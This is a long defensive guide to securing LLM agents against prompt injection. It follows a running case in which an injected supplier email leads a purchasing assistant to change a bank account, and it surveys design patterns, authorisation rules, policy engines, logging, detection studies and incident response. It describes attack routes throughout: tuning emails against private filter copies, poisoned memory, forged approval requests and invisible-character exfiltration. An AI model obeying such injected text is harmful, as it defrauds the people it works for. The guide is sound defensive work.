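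This benefit shrinks if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Several of the classifiers are publicly available, so an attacker could run a private copy of one, revise the email until it passes, and send only the final version. The manufacturer would then see one email and no alerts. Keeping the choice of filter secret might delay this, but anyone can rent the same commercial products. David C advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to look for vendors who understand how their products reduce it.

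How much a filter deters attackers also depends on what they stand to gain. Someone who wants a product recommended in a summary may give up after a few failures. A thief after the €18,400 payment could easily send 500 emails, so the company also needs limits on what the assistant's tools can do.

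## Limits on what a manipulated agent can do

A thief who keeps emailing the purchasing assistant may eventually get a message past both the filter and the model. The company's loss then depends on what the assistant can complete without anyone else's agreement. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) defines an agent's "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential result it can produce before another independent decision is required. The purchasing assistant can't complete a payment, because a finance employee has to release it, but it can replace a supplier's bank account or email one supplier's prices to another without asking anyone.

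A company can reduce the effect of an attack on its assistant by giving the assistant fewer capabilities, or by using ordinary software to restrict how it uses them. Neither approach requires the model to recognise the attack.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three, as the purchasing assistant does, into finding private data and sending it out.

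Willison lists 17 products in which researchers had found this kind of attack since April 2023, including Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. A company that combines tools from several MCP servers has no single vendor to make such a fix. Sometimes one server is enough for the attack, as with GitHub's, which could read public reports filed by an attacker, open private code and publish what it found.

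The trifecta only concerns data theft. The bank-details attack steals no data, so the manufacturer could break up the trifecta by taking away the assistant's email-sending tool and still lose €18,400.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and covers harmful actions as well as theft. It labels three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
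- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the company must validate them in another reliable way. The bank-details attack uses all three, so the rule would require supervision of the purchasing assistant.

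Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders (BC), run it without any sensitive data (AC), or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (AB). An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. For example, it could search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

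Meta's diagram of the rule, described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labels every combination of two properties "Safe", which is too generous. An agent with A and C but no private data could still publish an attacker's links on the manufacturer's public page. The purchasing assistant, with A and B but no ability to act, could tell a clerk that the packaging supplier has a new account, and the clerk might make the change. Meta considers misinformation in an agent's answer a lower-consequence outcome that its rule does not cover, but here it could cost as much as the original attack.

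Restricting an agent's email to trusted recipients also leaves a gap. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out that an email to a colleague may not leak data but could be used to ask them to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert.

Memory also causes a problem because the rule applies to each session separately. The purchasing assistant might read outside mail in one session and edit supplier records in the next, but its saved notes could carry the attacker's text from the first to the second. The company would have to treat those notes as untrusted input too.

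Meta calls the rule a supplement to older principles such as least privilege. The rule is a good way to quickly find the agents that need closer attention, but it does not determine which of the purchasing assistant's tool calls are safe.

### Six designs and what they forbid

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can meet this standard reliably. Instead, they describe six designs that make an agent more secure by limiting the tasks it can perform.

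| Design | What it forbids | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Returning tool results to the model, which only chooses from a fixed list of actions | Influence the choice, if the attacker's text is in the user's request |
| Plan-then-execute | Changing the list of tool calls after the model has made its plan | Change the arguments, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | Letting one document affect how the system processes another | Make the system misclassify the attacker's own document |
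| Dual LLM | Showing untrusted text to the model that can use tools | Corrupt what a second model extracts from the text |
| Code-then-execute | Departing from a program that the model writes before seeing outside data | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Keeping the user's request in the context after it has led to a tool call | Influence that first tool call |

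Map-reduce would suit a purchasing assistant that only had to sort invoices from other mail. A separate model without tools would read each message and answer yes or no. An injection could make the model answer yes, but the attacker could get the same result by sending a real invoice.

A fixed plan gives less protection when the tools are powerful. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant organises a user's files with a plan that permits only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still make the assistant find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

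The designs also differ in how much usefulness they give up. A database assistant that cannot see its query results cannot judge whether they answer the question. An email and calendar assistant loses little by following a fixed plan, because its choice of actions rarely needs to depend on what a stranger wrote. These conclusions come from ten worked examples, which compare possible designs but don't measure how often attacks succeed against them.

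### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti and others published CaMeL in 2025, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues cite their framework as an instance of the code-then-execute design. It also borrows the separate reading model of the dual-LLM design. Suppose the employee again asks the purchasing assistant to check the packaging supplier's invoice, prepare the payment and tell the supplier when to expect it. In simplified form, a CaMeL-style assistant might write this program:

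```
mail    = read_mail(sender = "packaging supplier", date = today)
invoice = reader("find the order number and amount", mail)
order   = look_up_order(supplier = "packaging supplier", status = "unpaid")

if order.number == invoice.number and order.amount == invoice.amount:
    payment_date = prepare_payment(order)
    send_email(to = order.supplier, text = payment_date)
```

1. The planning model writes the program from the employee's request and the list of tools. It has not seen the email.
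2. A second model, called "reader" in the program, reads the email and returns the order number and the amount. It has no tools, so an injection can make it return false values but cannot make it act.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and attaches labels to each value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. The invoice amount carries the label of the email, and so does anything the software calculates from it.
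4. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels on the arguments with a policy for that tool. For example, the policy for sending email might require that the recipient may read everything in the message.

The bank-details attack fails because the program never calls the tool that edits supplier records. The employee didn't ask to change the account, and the email arrives too late to add that step. If the invoice matches the order, the assistant prepares a payment to the supplier's existing account.

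The design guarantees that untrusted data cannot make the assistant call a tool that is not in the program. A filter might let one malicious email in 500 through, but this guarantee holds however the attacker words the email. But it depends on an honest request from the employee, a sensible plan, and software that runs the program and applies the policies correctly.

CaMeL does not guarantee that the data is true. A false invoice with the wrong amount would stop the payment, and one with the right order number and amount could trigger it early. The software could apply the email's label to everything inside the "if" block, because the email helps decide whether those lines run, but a strict payment policy would then block payment of the genuine invoice too. If the employee only wanted a summary of the email, CaMeL could not stop the summary from repeating the attacker's claims.

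A CaMeL-style assistant would also struggle with some ordinary requests. If the employee types "deal with whatever the packaging supplier wants", the right actions depend on the email, which the planning model can't read. The program could fail on an invoice that covers two orders, where an ordinary agent would read the invoice and adapt. Rewriting a failed program takes more model runs. Someone also has to maintain a policy for every tool, which is manageable for five tools but much harder for a company with hundreds.

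### An authorisation rule for each call

Labels allow a more general rule, which also works for requests that do include a sensitive action. The software should allow a tool call only if the user may make it, every argument comes from a source trusted enough for that tool, and every recipient may read the data being sent. For a user u, a tool t and arguments a₁, …, aₙ, the conditions are:

(u, t) ∈ R

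trust(aᵢ) ≥ required(t, i) for every i

recipients(call) ⊆ readers(aᵢ) for every i

Here R is the set of tools each user may use, trust(aᵢ) is the trust level of an argument's source, and required(t, i) is the minimum level the tool accepts for that argument. A value calculated from several others takes the lowest of their trust levels, and only people who may read all the inputs may read the result. The second condition implements a test in OpenAI's guide, which tells companies to check that untrusted content cannot authorise sensitive actions.

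Suppose the manufacturer assigns trust level 0 to outside text, 1 to its own records, and 2 to the employee's request. The table shows how the rule applies when an assistant's model has been deceived and attempts every step of the bank-details attack.

| Call | May the employee make it? | Are the sources trusted enough? | May the recipients read the data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | Yes | Yes: the supplier's name comes from the request (2), and the tool needs 0 | Yes: it stays in the company | Allowed |
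| Edit supplier record | Yes | No: the account number comes from the email (0), and the tool needs 2 | Yes: it stays in the company | Blocked |
| Prepare payment | Yes | Yes: the order and the old account come from company records (1), and the tool needs 1 | Yes: it goes to the finance system | Allowed, to the old account |

The third call is safe only if the second fails. If the software allowed the edit, the attacker's account number would become part of the supplier record, and the payment tool would treat it as a company record with a trust level of 1. The company must check values before it stores them, or store their original labels with them. The same applies to the assistant's saved notes.

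The rule would also block a legitimate request. Suppose the packaging supplier really has changed banks and emails its new account number. The employee telephones the supplier, confirms the number and asks the assistant to copy it from the email into the supplier record. The software blocks this update, as it does the thief's, because the number comes from an outside email.

The employee could give the number a trust level of 2 by typing it into the request, but pasting it from a thief's email without telephoning anyone would have the same effect. The manufacturer could instead raise the trust level only when finance has recorded a call confirming that exact number, as its telephone rule requires.

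With an ordinary agent, the rule would block legitimate payments as well as fraudulent ones. Any part of the agent's output could depend on the email in its context, so every later argument would have a trust level of 0. A company that can't track individual values could still write narrower checks, such as requiring the account in a payment to match one that finance had confirmed earlier.

### Agent identity and short-lived credentials

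The rule's first condition requires the company to know which user an agent is acting for. Some deployments make this impossible. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, reports that its members have described private equity firms whose AI assistants log in with the partners' credentials, and insurance companies whose agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. In both cases the logs attribute the agent's actions to the person. These accounts are anecdotal, so they don't show how common the practice is.

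NIST's *Back to the Future* argues that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, linked to the user or system that operates it. It also warns against long-lived access keys, which work for anyone who obtains them and are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. Companies can instead issue tokens that expire after a few minutes, and a standard called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) can make a stolen token useless to someone who lacks the matching secret key.

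Short-lived credentials would limit the damage from a theft like the one in the LiteLLM attack, but they would not stop the bank-details attack, because there the assistant uses its own valid credentials within a minute of reading the email.

Limiting what each credential permits would help more. OpenAI's guide describes a token for the whole task, which the agent's software exchanges for narrower credentials, each for a particular system and action. For the packaging invoice, these might let the assistant read the supplier's mail, look up its orders and prepare one payment. They would not let it edit the supplier record, so the supplier database would reject the attacker's change. The software has to set these limits from the employee's request, because if the model could obtain wider permissions after reading the email, the attacker could use it to get them.

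Agents often pass work to each other, and each handover should reduce the authority that goes with it. NIST points to several standards that could help:

- OAuth 2.0 already lets people delegate access to software without sharing a password.
- Rich Authorization Requests add detail to a permission. A company might use them to limit a payment permission to one supplier.
- Transaction Tokens, which are still in development, would carry information about the original authorisation through a chain of people and agents.

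These standards show who gave an agent its authority but not where its data came from, so the authorisation rule needs its second condition.

NIST began a project on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). On 27 October it published ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the concept paper drew more than 600 responses, which helped shape the tenets.

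According to Biometric Update's summary of the tenets, each agent should have an identity distinct from the people and systems it works for, and the company should be able to trace it to whoever launched it. The tenets also call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and for a person to be involved when the stakes are high. The system should keep an agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to attempt, and record the agent's actions in a log that the agent cannot alter.

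Stopping a confused deputy attack takes several tenets together: delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions, which always give the same answer for the same inputs. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not meet every tenet. It plans to demonstrate working systems and publish a practice guide with example designs.

### Policy engines and how far researchers have tested them

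A runtime policy engine is software that intercepts each tool call and decides what to do with it. *Agentao* (2026), a paper on software for running agents, writes the decision as a function:

D: T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

Agentao decides how to handle a tool call based on the tool, its arguments, the current state of the system and the policy. One possible decision, PROMPT, is to ask a person. Agentao can also apply some absolute prohibitions before ordinary rules. A company could use this to ensure that a broad rule permitting edits to supplier records never overrides a narrower ban on changing bank accounts.

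*AgentGuard* (2026) puts the decision on a separate server. Developers add about ten lines of code to an agent, which then sends the details of each call to the server. The server can apply fixed rules, consult a language model or refer the call to a person. The fixed rules are the safest option, because an attacker's text could also deceive the reviewing language model.

Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, specifies what such an engine should do. An AARM system would compare each action with the company's policy, the user's original request and everything the agent has done in the session. It sorts actions into four categories:

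- Forbidden actions, such as deleting the production database, which it always blocks.
- Actions that policy normally permits but the session makes suspicious, such as sending an email just after reading customer records.
- Actions that policy normally forbids but the user clearly asked for, such as deleting the user's own test data.
- Actions it can't yet judge, which it suspends until it has more information or a person has reviewed them.

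The thief's change of bank account probably belongs in the second category, because the assistant has permission to make it but the employee only asked for a payment. But an engine might classify the change as a reasonable step towards paying an invoice. AARM leaves the method of comparison to whoever builds the system, so protection could vary widely between products.

ToolGuardian, by Ravindran and Deochake, checks individual calls and also checks tools before the company admits them. It collects evidence from a tool's description, its activity on the operating system, its effects in a trial run and its source code, and applies written logical rules to that evidence. A trial run might have revealed the blind copies in postmark-mcp, but only if someone had repeated it for version 1.0.16.

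The researchers tested this vetting on 16 tools, half of them malicious. ToolGuardian did best without the source-code evidence, judging 14 of the 16 correctly. Judging by the published scores, it blocked six of the eight malicious tools and none of the harmless ones. Adding source code exposed more risks but made it block more harmless tools. In the separate test on 20 tool-use scenarios, a hand-written program and a language model did as well as the logical rules when they had complete instructions, so that test does not show which method is best.

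*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) makes its rules more exact by writing the policy in Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can check. When the engine blocks a call, it can report to the agent which rule the call broke. It can also search for a similar call that serves the user's purpose and prove that the policy permits it, without using the model.

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. Without a guard, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbade. With LEANGUARD, they executed none, and when they received feedback on blocked calls, their task success did not change significantly. Four of the five models had higher task success with feedback than when calls were refused without feedback.

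| Engine | What it checks | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| AARM (Errico) | Each action against policy, the user's request and the session so far | None: a specification for others to build |
| ToolGuardian (Ravindran and Deochake) | Each tool before use, then each call against the task and earlier calls | 16 tools and 20 scenarios |
| LEANGUARD (Sankar and colleagues) | Each call against a formal policy | Five models on a public benchmark |

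It is not very surprising that LEANGUARD let no forbidden calls through, because the same policy blocked the calls and defined which ones were forbidden. The result on task success is more useful, since it suggests that strict checks need not make an agent much less successful at its tasks. But the benchmark has no planted instructions, so the forbidden calls were the models' own mistakes. None of these tests shows how an engine would perform against an attacker who knew its policy and looked for a harmful call that the policy permits.

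A company must also decide where to put the check. OpenAI's guide recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For the purchasing assistant, a check in the supplier database would cover every change of bank account, including those that clerks make by hand, while a check in the agent's software would miss any change that reached the database another way. Some controls have had flaws that let attackers get past them, including allow-lists, which permit only approved actions or destinations, and sandboxes, which isolate a program from the rest of a computer.

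### Human approval and fatigue

Many of these designs send difficult cases to a person, but people can only review so many. Suppose the purchasing assistant processes 300 invoices a day with four tool calls each. If an employee had to approve every call and spent 15 seconds on each, the work would take

300 × 4 × 15 seconds = 5 hours a day.

Few people reviewing an agent's requests for approval would still be reading them carefully by the fourth hour. Agents that ask too often can train people to click "allow" just to keep the work moving. NIST compares this to attacks in which a thief sends so many login prompts to someone's phone that they eventually approve one. The comparison is plausible, but a company cannot use it to work out how many requests a reviewer can handle before they start to miss attacks. Errico notes that agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute, far too many for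 a person to review as they happen.

The manufacturer could ask for approval only when a supplier's bank account changes. At 400 changes a year and 250 working days, that is fewer than two a day, which leaves enough time to telephone the supplier about each one.

Fewer approval requests only help if each one shows what the reviewer needs to know. OpenAI's guide recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because a familiar tool's name is not enough. The approval dialog in the WhatsApp demonstration showed a telephone number but left the stolen messages off screen. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even a careful reviewer could miss data that an attacker had encoded in invisible characters. They add that reviewing actions could be much harder through a voice assistant than on a desktop computer.

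Attackers can also target the approval process. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval requests or made the displayed action differ from the one the agent carried out. MCP's elicitation feature lets tool servers ask the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that an agent could use it to request passwords, and the MCP specification warns against using it to request sensitive information.

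Letting a person approve a whole plan at once, which NIST calls a "flight plan", also reduces the number of requests. This would fit a CaMeL-style assistant well, because its program exists before it reads the email. The employee could see that the program prepares a payment and changes no bank account. But the employee would not yet know the amount or the order number, so finance would still have to check the payment before releasing it.

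## Monitoring and incident response

Suppose the manufacturer has not yet built its check on bank account changes, and the bank-details attack succeeds. Finance releases the €18,400. Three weeks later the real packaging supplier calls to ask why nobody has paid. The company has to find out why the assistant changed the account and whether it changed other suppliers' accounts, using only the records it was already keeping.

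### What to record

An ordinary application log might record that the assistant's service account changed a bank account number at 09:14, but not why. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. An investigator also needs to know where each part of the context came from, which user the agent represented, why the software allowed the call, and what the call did in the receiving system. The versions of the model and the system prompt matter because either may have changed before anyone investigates.

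For the call that changed the account, the record might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time and place in the task | 12 May, 09:14:32; session 7731, third model run |
| User represented | Purchasing employee 214 |
| Agent and account | Purchasing assistant, under its service account |
| Versions | Model version; system prompt version 31; hash of each tool description |
| Context, with sources | System prompt and tool descriptions (developer); saved note 88 (earlier session); request (employee 214); email 5502 (outside sender); order 48213 (order database) |
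| Tool call and arguments | Edit supplier record: packaging supplier; bank account; new number ending 9026 |
| Source of the new number | Email 5502 |
| Authorisation decision | Allowed: the service account may edit this field |
| Effect in the supplier database | Change 90417: account ending 4471 replaced by account ending 9026 |

An ordinary agent doesn't track where individual values come from, but its scaffolding can search the context for a value, such as a new account number, and find that it appears only in an email. This search would fail if the model had calculated or reworded the value.

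The last row comes from the supplier database's own log. The scaffolding can record only what it sent and what the tool returned, and a tool's response may omit some of its actions. Calls to postmark-mcp looked normal from the agent's side, but the mail service's record of recipients would probably have shown the blind copies. A log on a separate system can also survive if an attacker takes over the agent's server. The supplier database's log holds the old account number, which the company needs to undo the change. If the scaffolding sends its session number with each call, an analyst can match the two logs exactly.

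Storing the full context need not take much space. A task with 5 million input tokens produces roughly 20 MB of text at four characters per token, and most of that text is repeated. If the software stores each email or tool result once and records only their identifiers for each call, the total could fall below 1 MB.

### Telemetry standards are still changing

The open-source monitoring project OpenTelemetry defines common names for some of this data in its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, which are still in development. The conventions cover model inputs and outputs, measurements, and spans, which are records of single operations such as a model call or a step by an agent. With common names, the manufacturer could use one rule to search the logs of two vendors' agents.

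But the conventions have changed several times. According to the database vendor Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Version 1.38 added details of tool calls, version 1.39 added conventions for MCP, and version 1.40 added a span for retrieval. A detection rule that searches for the old field name would find nothing in newer logs, and the security team might wrongly conclude that there had been no attack. Software that already used the conventions keeps producing its old version by default, so one company could easily have logs in both the old and new formats.

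In June 2026 the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository. Wang (2026) reports that as of 21 August they were still in development and had no official release, and recommends using them while tracking versions. The manufacturer may still need its own fields for authorisation decisions and the sources of arguments.

### Signs of an attack

An analyst can compare the assistant's actions with the employee's request, which did not include a new bank account. This comparison is harder to automate, because a legitimate invoice may also mention a change of bank.

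A narrow rule avoids the problem. The central log system could raise an alert at the first payment to any recently changed account, using only the logs of the supplier database and the finance system. At the manufacturer's rate of account changes, the rule would raise fewer than two alerts per working day. It would catch the bank-details attack whether the false number came from an email, a saved note or a deceived clerk. However, it covers only one kind of harm, which somebody had to anticipate.

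David C expects that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls could also reveal its early stages. For example, an attacker who doesn't know the supplier database's field names might cause several invalid edits before one works. In the manufacturer's case, every call succeeded because no check existed to reject any. A control that blocks calls therefore also produces failures that the security team can detect. An attacker who practises on a private copy of the assistant would cause fewer of these failures.

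The company can also plant decoy data. NIST's current incident response guide, SP 800-61r3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), recommends deception technology as part of monitoring. The manufacturer might add an invented supplier with an invented price list to its order database. An agent might read the decoy for a legitimate report on all suppliers, but the invented prices should never appear in an outgoing email, so an alert on those prices would rarely be false. The decoy would catch an agent that was copying price lists, but not the bank-details attack, which involves only one real supplier.

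### What published detection tests found

Researchers have also built detectors that learn from examples. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that learns which sequences of tool calls are normal and under what conditions each one makes sense. It first checks whether an incoming sequence has appeared before, then whether its details meet those conditions. One of the two test scenarios was a simulated procurement agent for a car manufacturer. Half of the 300 abnormal cases in that scenario used unfamiliar sequences, and the other half used familiar sequences with details that did not fit together. The bank-details attack would probably fall into the second group.

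*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) trains several kinds of classifier on the text of tool arguments and responses. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) labels every step of a session as harmless, the point where an injection entered, a hijacked action, or an injection the agent resisted. An investigator could use these labels to decide which actions to reverse. *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2026) trains a language model on security examples and uses it to judge OpenTelemetry traces.

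| Detector | Test data | Attacks or anomalies found | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, using GPT-OSS-120B | Simulated procurement agent | 93.3% | About 6% |
| Zavrak, XGBoost classifier | RAS-Eval, 80 tasks using MCP tools | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Zavrak, same kind of classifier | ATBench, shorter sessions with subtler attacks | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| Pinjari and Saint-Germain | Synthetic sessions in five fields | 98.5% | 1.5% of ordinary sessions; 2.9% of harmless ones that looked suspicious |
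| Del Rosario | 30 traces | 9 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

The 6% false-alarm rate follows from the precision, recall and accuracy that Liu and colleagues report; they do not state the rate itself. Those figures imply 18 false alarms among 300 harmless sessions. If the purchasing assistant processed 300 invoices a day in separate sessions, the manufacturer would get about 18 false alarms a day.

Del Rosario's model had answered 74% of a set of multiple-choice security questions correctly, but it misclassified all 15 harmless traces, calling ten malicious and five suspicious. One of these false alarms was a workflow that queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report. Del Rosario attributes the errors to training data in which an estimated 90% of examples concerned attacks. This suggests that a model with security knowledge still needs examples of a company's ordinary work to recognise harmless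 activity.

Small changes are also hard to detect. A neural network that Zavrak tested detected 87% of attacks that altered both the arguments and the responses of tools, but only 37% of those that altered the arguments alone. Replacing an account number is a similarly small change. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's detector missed 12 of 775 attacks. In 11 of those, the hijacked actions were internal, such as freezing a card, with no outside recipient to arouse suspicion. Editing a supplier record has no outside recipient either. However, in nine of the 12 the supposed injection contained no readable instruction, so errors in the data may explain some of the misses.

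Good field data are lacking. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's sessions all came from one generator, and simply looking up the identities in them was enough to classify 86% correctly. Zavrak's RAS-Eval attacks all ran on one model while the harmless sessions came from eight, so the classifier may partly have recognised that model's style. Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on a technology company's production agent, where it found 132 of 140 anomalies planted by an internal test team, but they report no false-alarm rate for that test. None of the four papers measures false alarms over months of a company's normal traffic.

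### Full logs and privacy

A full log of the purchasing assistant would contain suppliers' prices, employees' names, and any password pasted into an email, so a thief who could read it would have little need to attack the assistant. Privacy rules also push companies to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it, a practice called data minimisation.

Logging only metadata, such as tool names and the length of each response, would protect privacy but make attacks much harder to detect. Zavrak measured the difference with AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attacked session higher than a random harmless one (guessing gives 0.5). On RAS-Eval, a detector that used only metadata reached 0.64, while the same type of detector reached 0.92 with the content, and the best classifier reached 0.975. When Zavrak let the training and test data share tasks,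 a similar metadata-only detector appeared to reach 0.90, largely because it had learned to recognise the tasks. Buyers should therefore check how a vendor tested a metadata-only product.

One compromise is to keep metadata and hashes in the central log and put the content in a separate encrypted store, which investigators can open only with a second person's approval. A hash can show that two sessions read the same email, but nobody can recover the email from it.

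The manufacturer still has to choose how long to keep the content. A false note planted in memory may take effect a month or more after the email that caused it, so deleting content after 30 days could destroy the only evidence of its source. The manufacturer could instead keep the source text of each saved note for as long as the note exists. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile evidence preservation with their retention schedules and privacy duties before an incident.

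### Responding to the bank-details attack

Nelson and colleagues organise incident response around the detect, respond and recover functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and treat the other three functions as preparation. They leave out detailed technical instructions because these change too often. Their definition of an incident includes anything that jeopardises the integrity of information without lawful authority, so it covers the fraud even though no software malfunctioned. According to National Law Review, however, the US practices of October 2026 for agents that act uninstructed do not define actions caused by prompt injection as incidents.

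The company learned of this incident when the supplier telephoned. Nelson and colleagues recommend giving outsiders a way to report possible incidents, which here means that whoever answers the telephone in purchasing must know whom to tell. An analyst looks up the packaging supplier in the database log, finds change 90417 and follows its session number to the attacker's email. Finance calls the bank immediately, because the chance of recovering a transfer probably falls quickly.

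Next, the company stops the agent. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that a company which cannot tell how far an incident extends may suspend far more than necessary. With good logs, the manufacturer could disable the assistant's edit and payment tools and leave order look-ups running. Without good logs, it should probably switch off the whole assistant. Either way, it should copy the logs, notes and relevant emails before anyone cleans up.

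The company then revokes the assistant's credentials. The attacker never had them, but revoking them stops any session still running with the false information. The company should also replace any password or key that appeared in an affected context, because the assistant may have sent it out.

Quarantine comes before deletion. The company moves the attacker's email, and every note or document that may derive from it, to a place the assistant cannot search. To find these items, and the actions that followed from them, an analyst can work outwards from the email:

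A₀ = {the attacker's email}

Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ ∪ {everything written by a session that read an item in Aₖ}

The analyst repeats the second step until the set stops growing. Session 7731 read the email, wrote the new account number, made a payment and saved a note. If 14 later sessions read any of these, the analyst adds their payments, notes and replies to the set. Some of those sessions may have ignored the false information, so an item in the set needs checking but isn't necessarily wrong. Checking 15 sessions is still far easier than checking three weeks of work, or about 4,500 invoices at 300 a day.

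The method misses a second email with different wording, so the company should also search every supplier record for the thief's account number and look for similar messages in other mailboxes. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search of other potential targets can let an incident continue there unnoticed.

Some actions are easy to reverse. An employee can find the old account number in the database log, confirm it with the supplier by telephone and restore it, and finance can cancel any payment it hasn't released. But if the assistant emailed one supplier's prices to another, the company can't undo the disclosure. It can only inform the supplier whose prices were disclosed, as its contracts and the law may require.

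Finally, the company restores normal service. Nelson and colleagues recommend checking backups for signs of compromise before using them. A backup of the assistant's memory from the day after the attack would contain the false note, while one from the day before would lack three weeks of genuine notes. Removing only the affected notes preserves more, if the logs identify them. The edit tool should stay off until the check on account changes is working.

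### Differences from a software incident

NIST is considering how to adapt SP 800-61, its incident response guide, to AI. Nelson's slides, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), include incidents in which an AI system is the victim or target. Japan AISI argues that frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately address situations unique to AI, including decisions whose reasons nobody can observe.

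After the LiteLLM attack, companies could replace the malicious versions with a clean one. The manufacturer has no equivalent patch, because persuasive text sometimes misleads current models. Blocking the sender stops only that sender, and further training might not protect against different wording. The lasting fix is a check outside the model, which the manufacturer can build itself. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, separates the responsibilities of AI providers and their customers in its incident response framework. A company that rents its model should agree on these responsibilities with the provider before it needs the provider's help.

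Replaying the incident may also give a different result. The serving software usually picks tokens partly at random, and the provider may have replaced the model since. Suppose the model follows this email 2% of the time. The number of replays needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success is

ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 149.

A few harmless replays therefore don't prove that the email is safe or that a new filter works. A check that runs outside the model is much easier to test. The company feeds it the recorded tool call, with the original arguments and user, and sees whether it blocks the call. The result will be the same each time as long as the rules and records don't change.

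Planted content can also outlast the clean-up. A search index stores chunks of text separately from the original document, so deleting a false product sheet may leave its text available to the assistant until someone updates the index. The attacker's email may survive in an archive or a forwarded thread, and the assistant could read it again months later. The incident file also contains the injection, so if the security team asks a model to summarise the case, that model will read the attacker's text and should have no tools that can change anything.

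## A security programme across the AI lifecycle

The manufacturer would have had much less to clean up if its check on bank account changes had been in place before the assistant started reading invoices. A lifecycle programme assigns people in advance to think of such a check during design, build it, and notice if a later change makes it useless.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard EN 304 223, groups 13 principles into five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. A company that buys most of its components needs a few more phases, because deciding whether to use AI, choosing suppliers and approving changes are usually different people's jobs.

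### The programme for the purchasing assistant

| Phase | Threat addressed | Existing process | What to add | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to use AI | A loss the company could not tolerate if the model obeyed an attacker | Business case and risk assessment | The worst result the assistant could complete; a comparison with ordinary software | Signed decision with a limit on losses | Head of purchasing |
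| Design | An email that leads to a change of bank account | Threat modelling and access design | A trust level for each data source; a check on account changes outside the model | Diagram of data flows, list of permissions, written rule | System architect |
| Development | Flaws in tools; a check that a programmer removes by accident | Code review and code scanning | A scanning rule that looks for the check; a version history for prompts | Scan results and prompt history | Lead developer |
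| Acquisition | A malicious package, a poisoned tool description or a weak model | Supplier review and dependency scanning | Fixed versions, hashes of tool descriptions, the company's own test of the model, contract terms on model changes | Approved list, test results and contract | IT supplier manager |
| Deployment | An injection that gets through the finished system | Penetration test and release approval | Red-team test on a full copy, then a launch in stages | Test report and release decision | Head of security |
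| Operation | An attack in progress; a false note in memory | Log monitoring and incident response | Sources of the context in the log, an alert on payments to new accounts, a rehearsed way to switch tools off | Logs, alerts and results of drills | Security operations |
| Change | A new model, prompt, tool, data source or permission that undoes an earlier decision | Change management | Triggers for new tests | Change record with test result | Assistant's owner in purchasing |
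| Retirement | Credentials and false notes that outlast the assistant | Closing accounts and disposing of data | Deletion of notes and search indexes; removal of tool connections | Record of deletions and revoked credentials | IT operations |

### Choices that are not obvious

The head of purchasing is a better choice than the security team to make the first decision, because that person answers for both fraud losses and late payments. Many companies would give the decision to the security team, which can estimate the worst result but doesn't know how much the department needs the tool that edits supplier records.

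The strictest official advice on this decision is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with its Five Eyes intelligence partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which rules out deciding which account receives €18,400. If the manufacturer followed this advice literally, the assistant could read invoices and look up orders, but a person would have to change the bank details.

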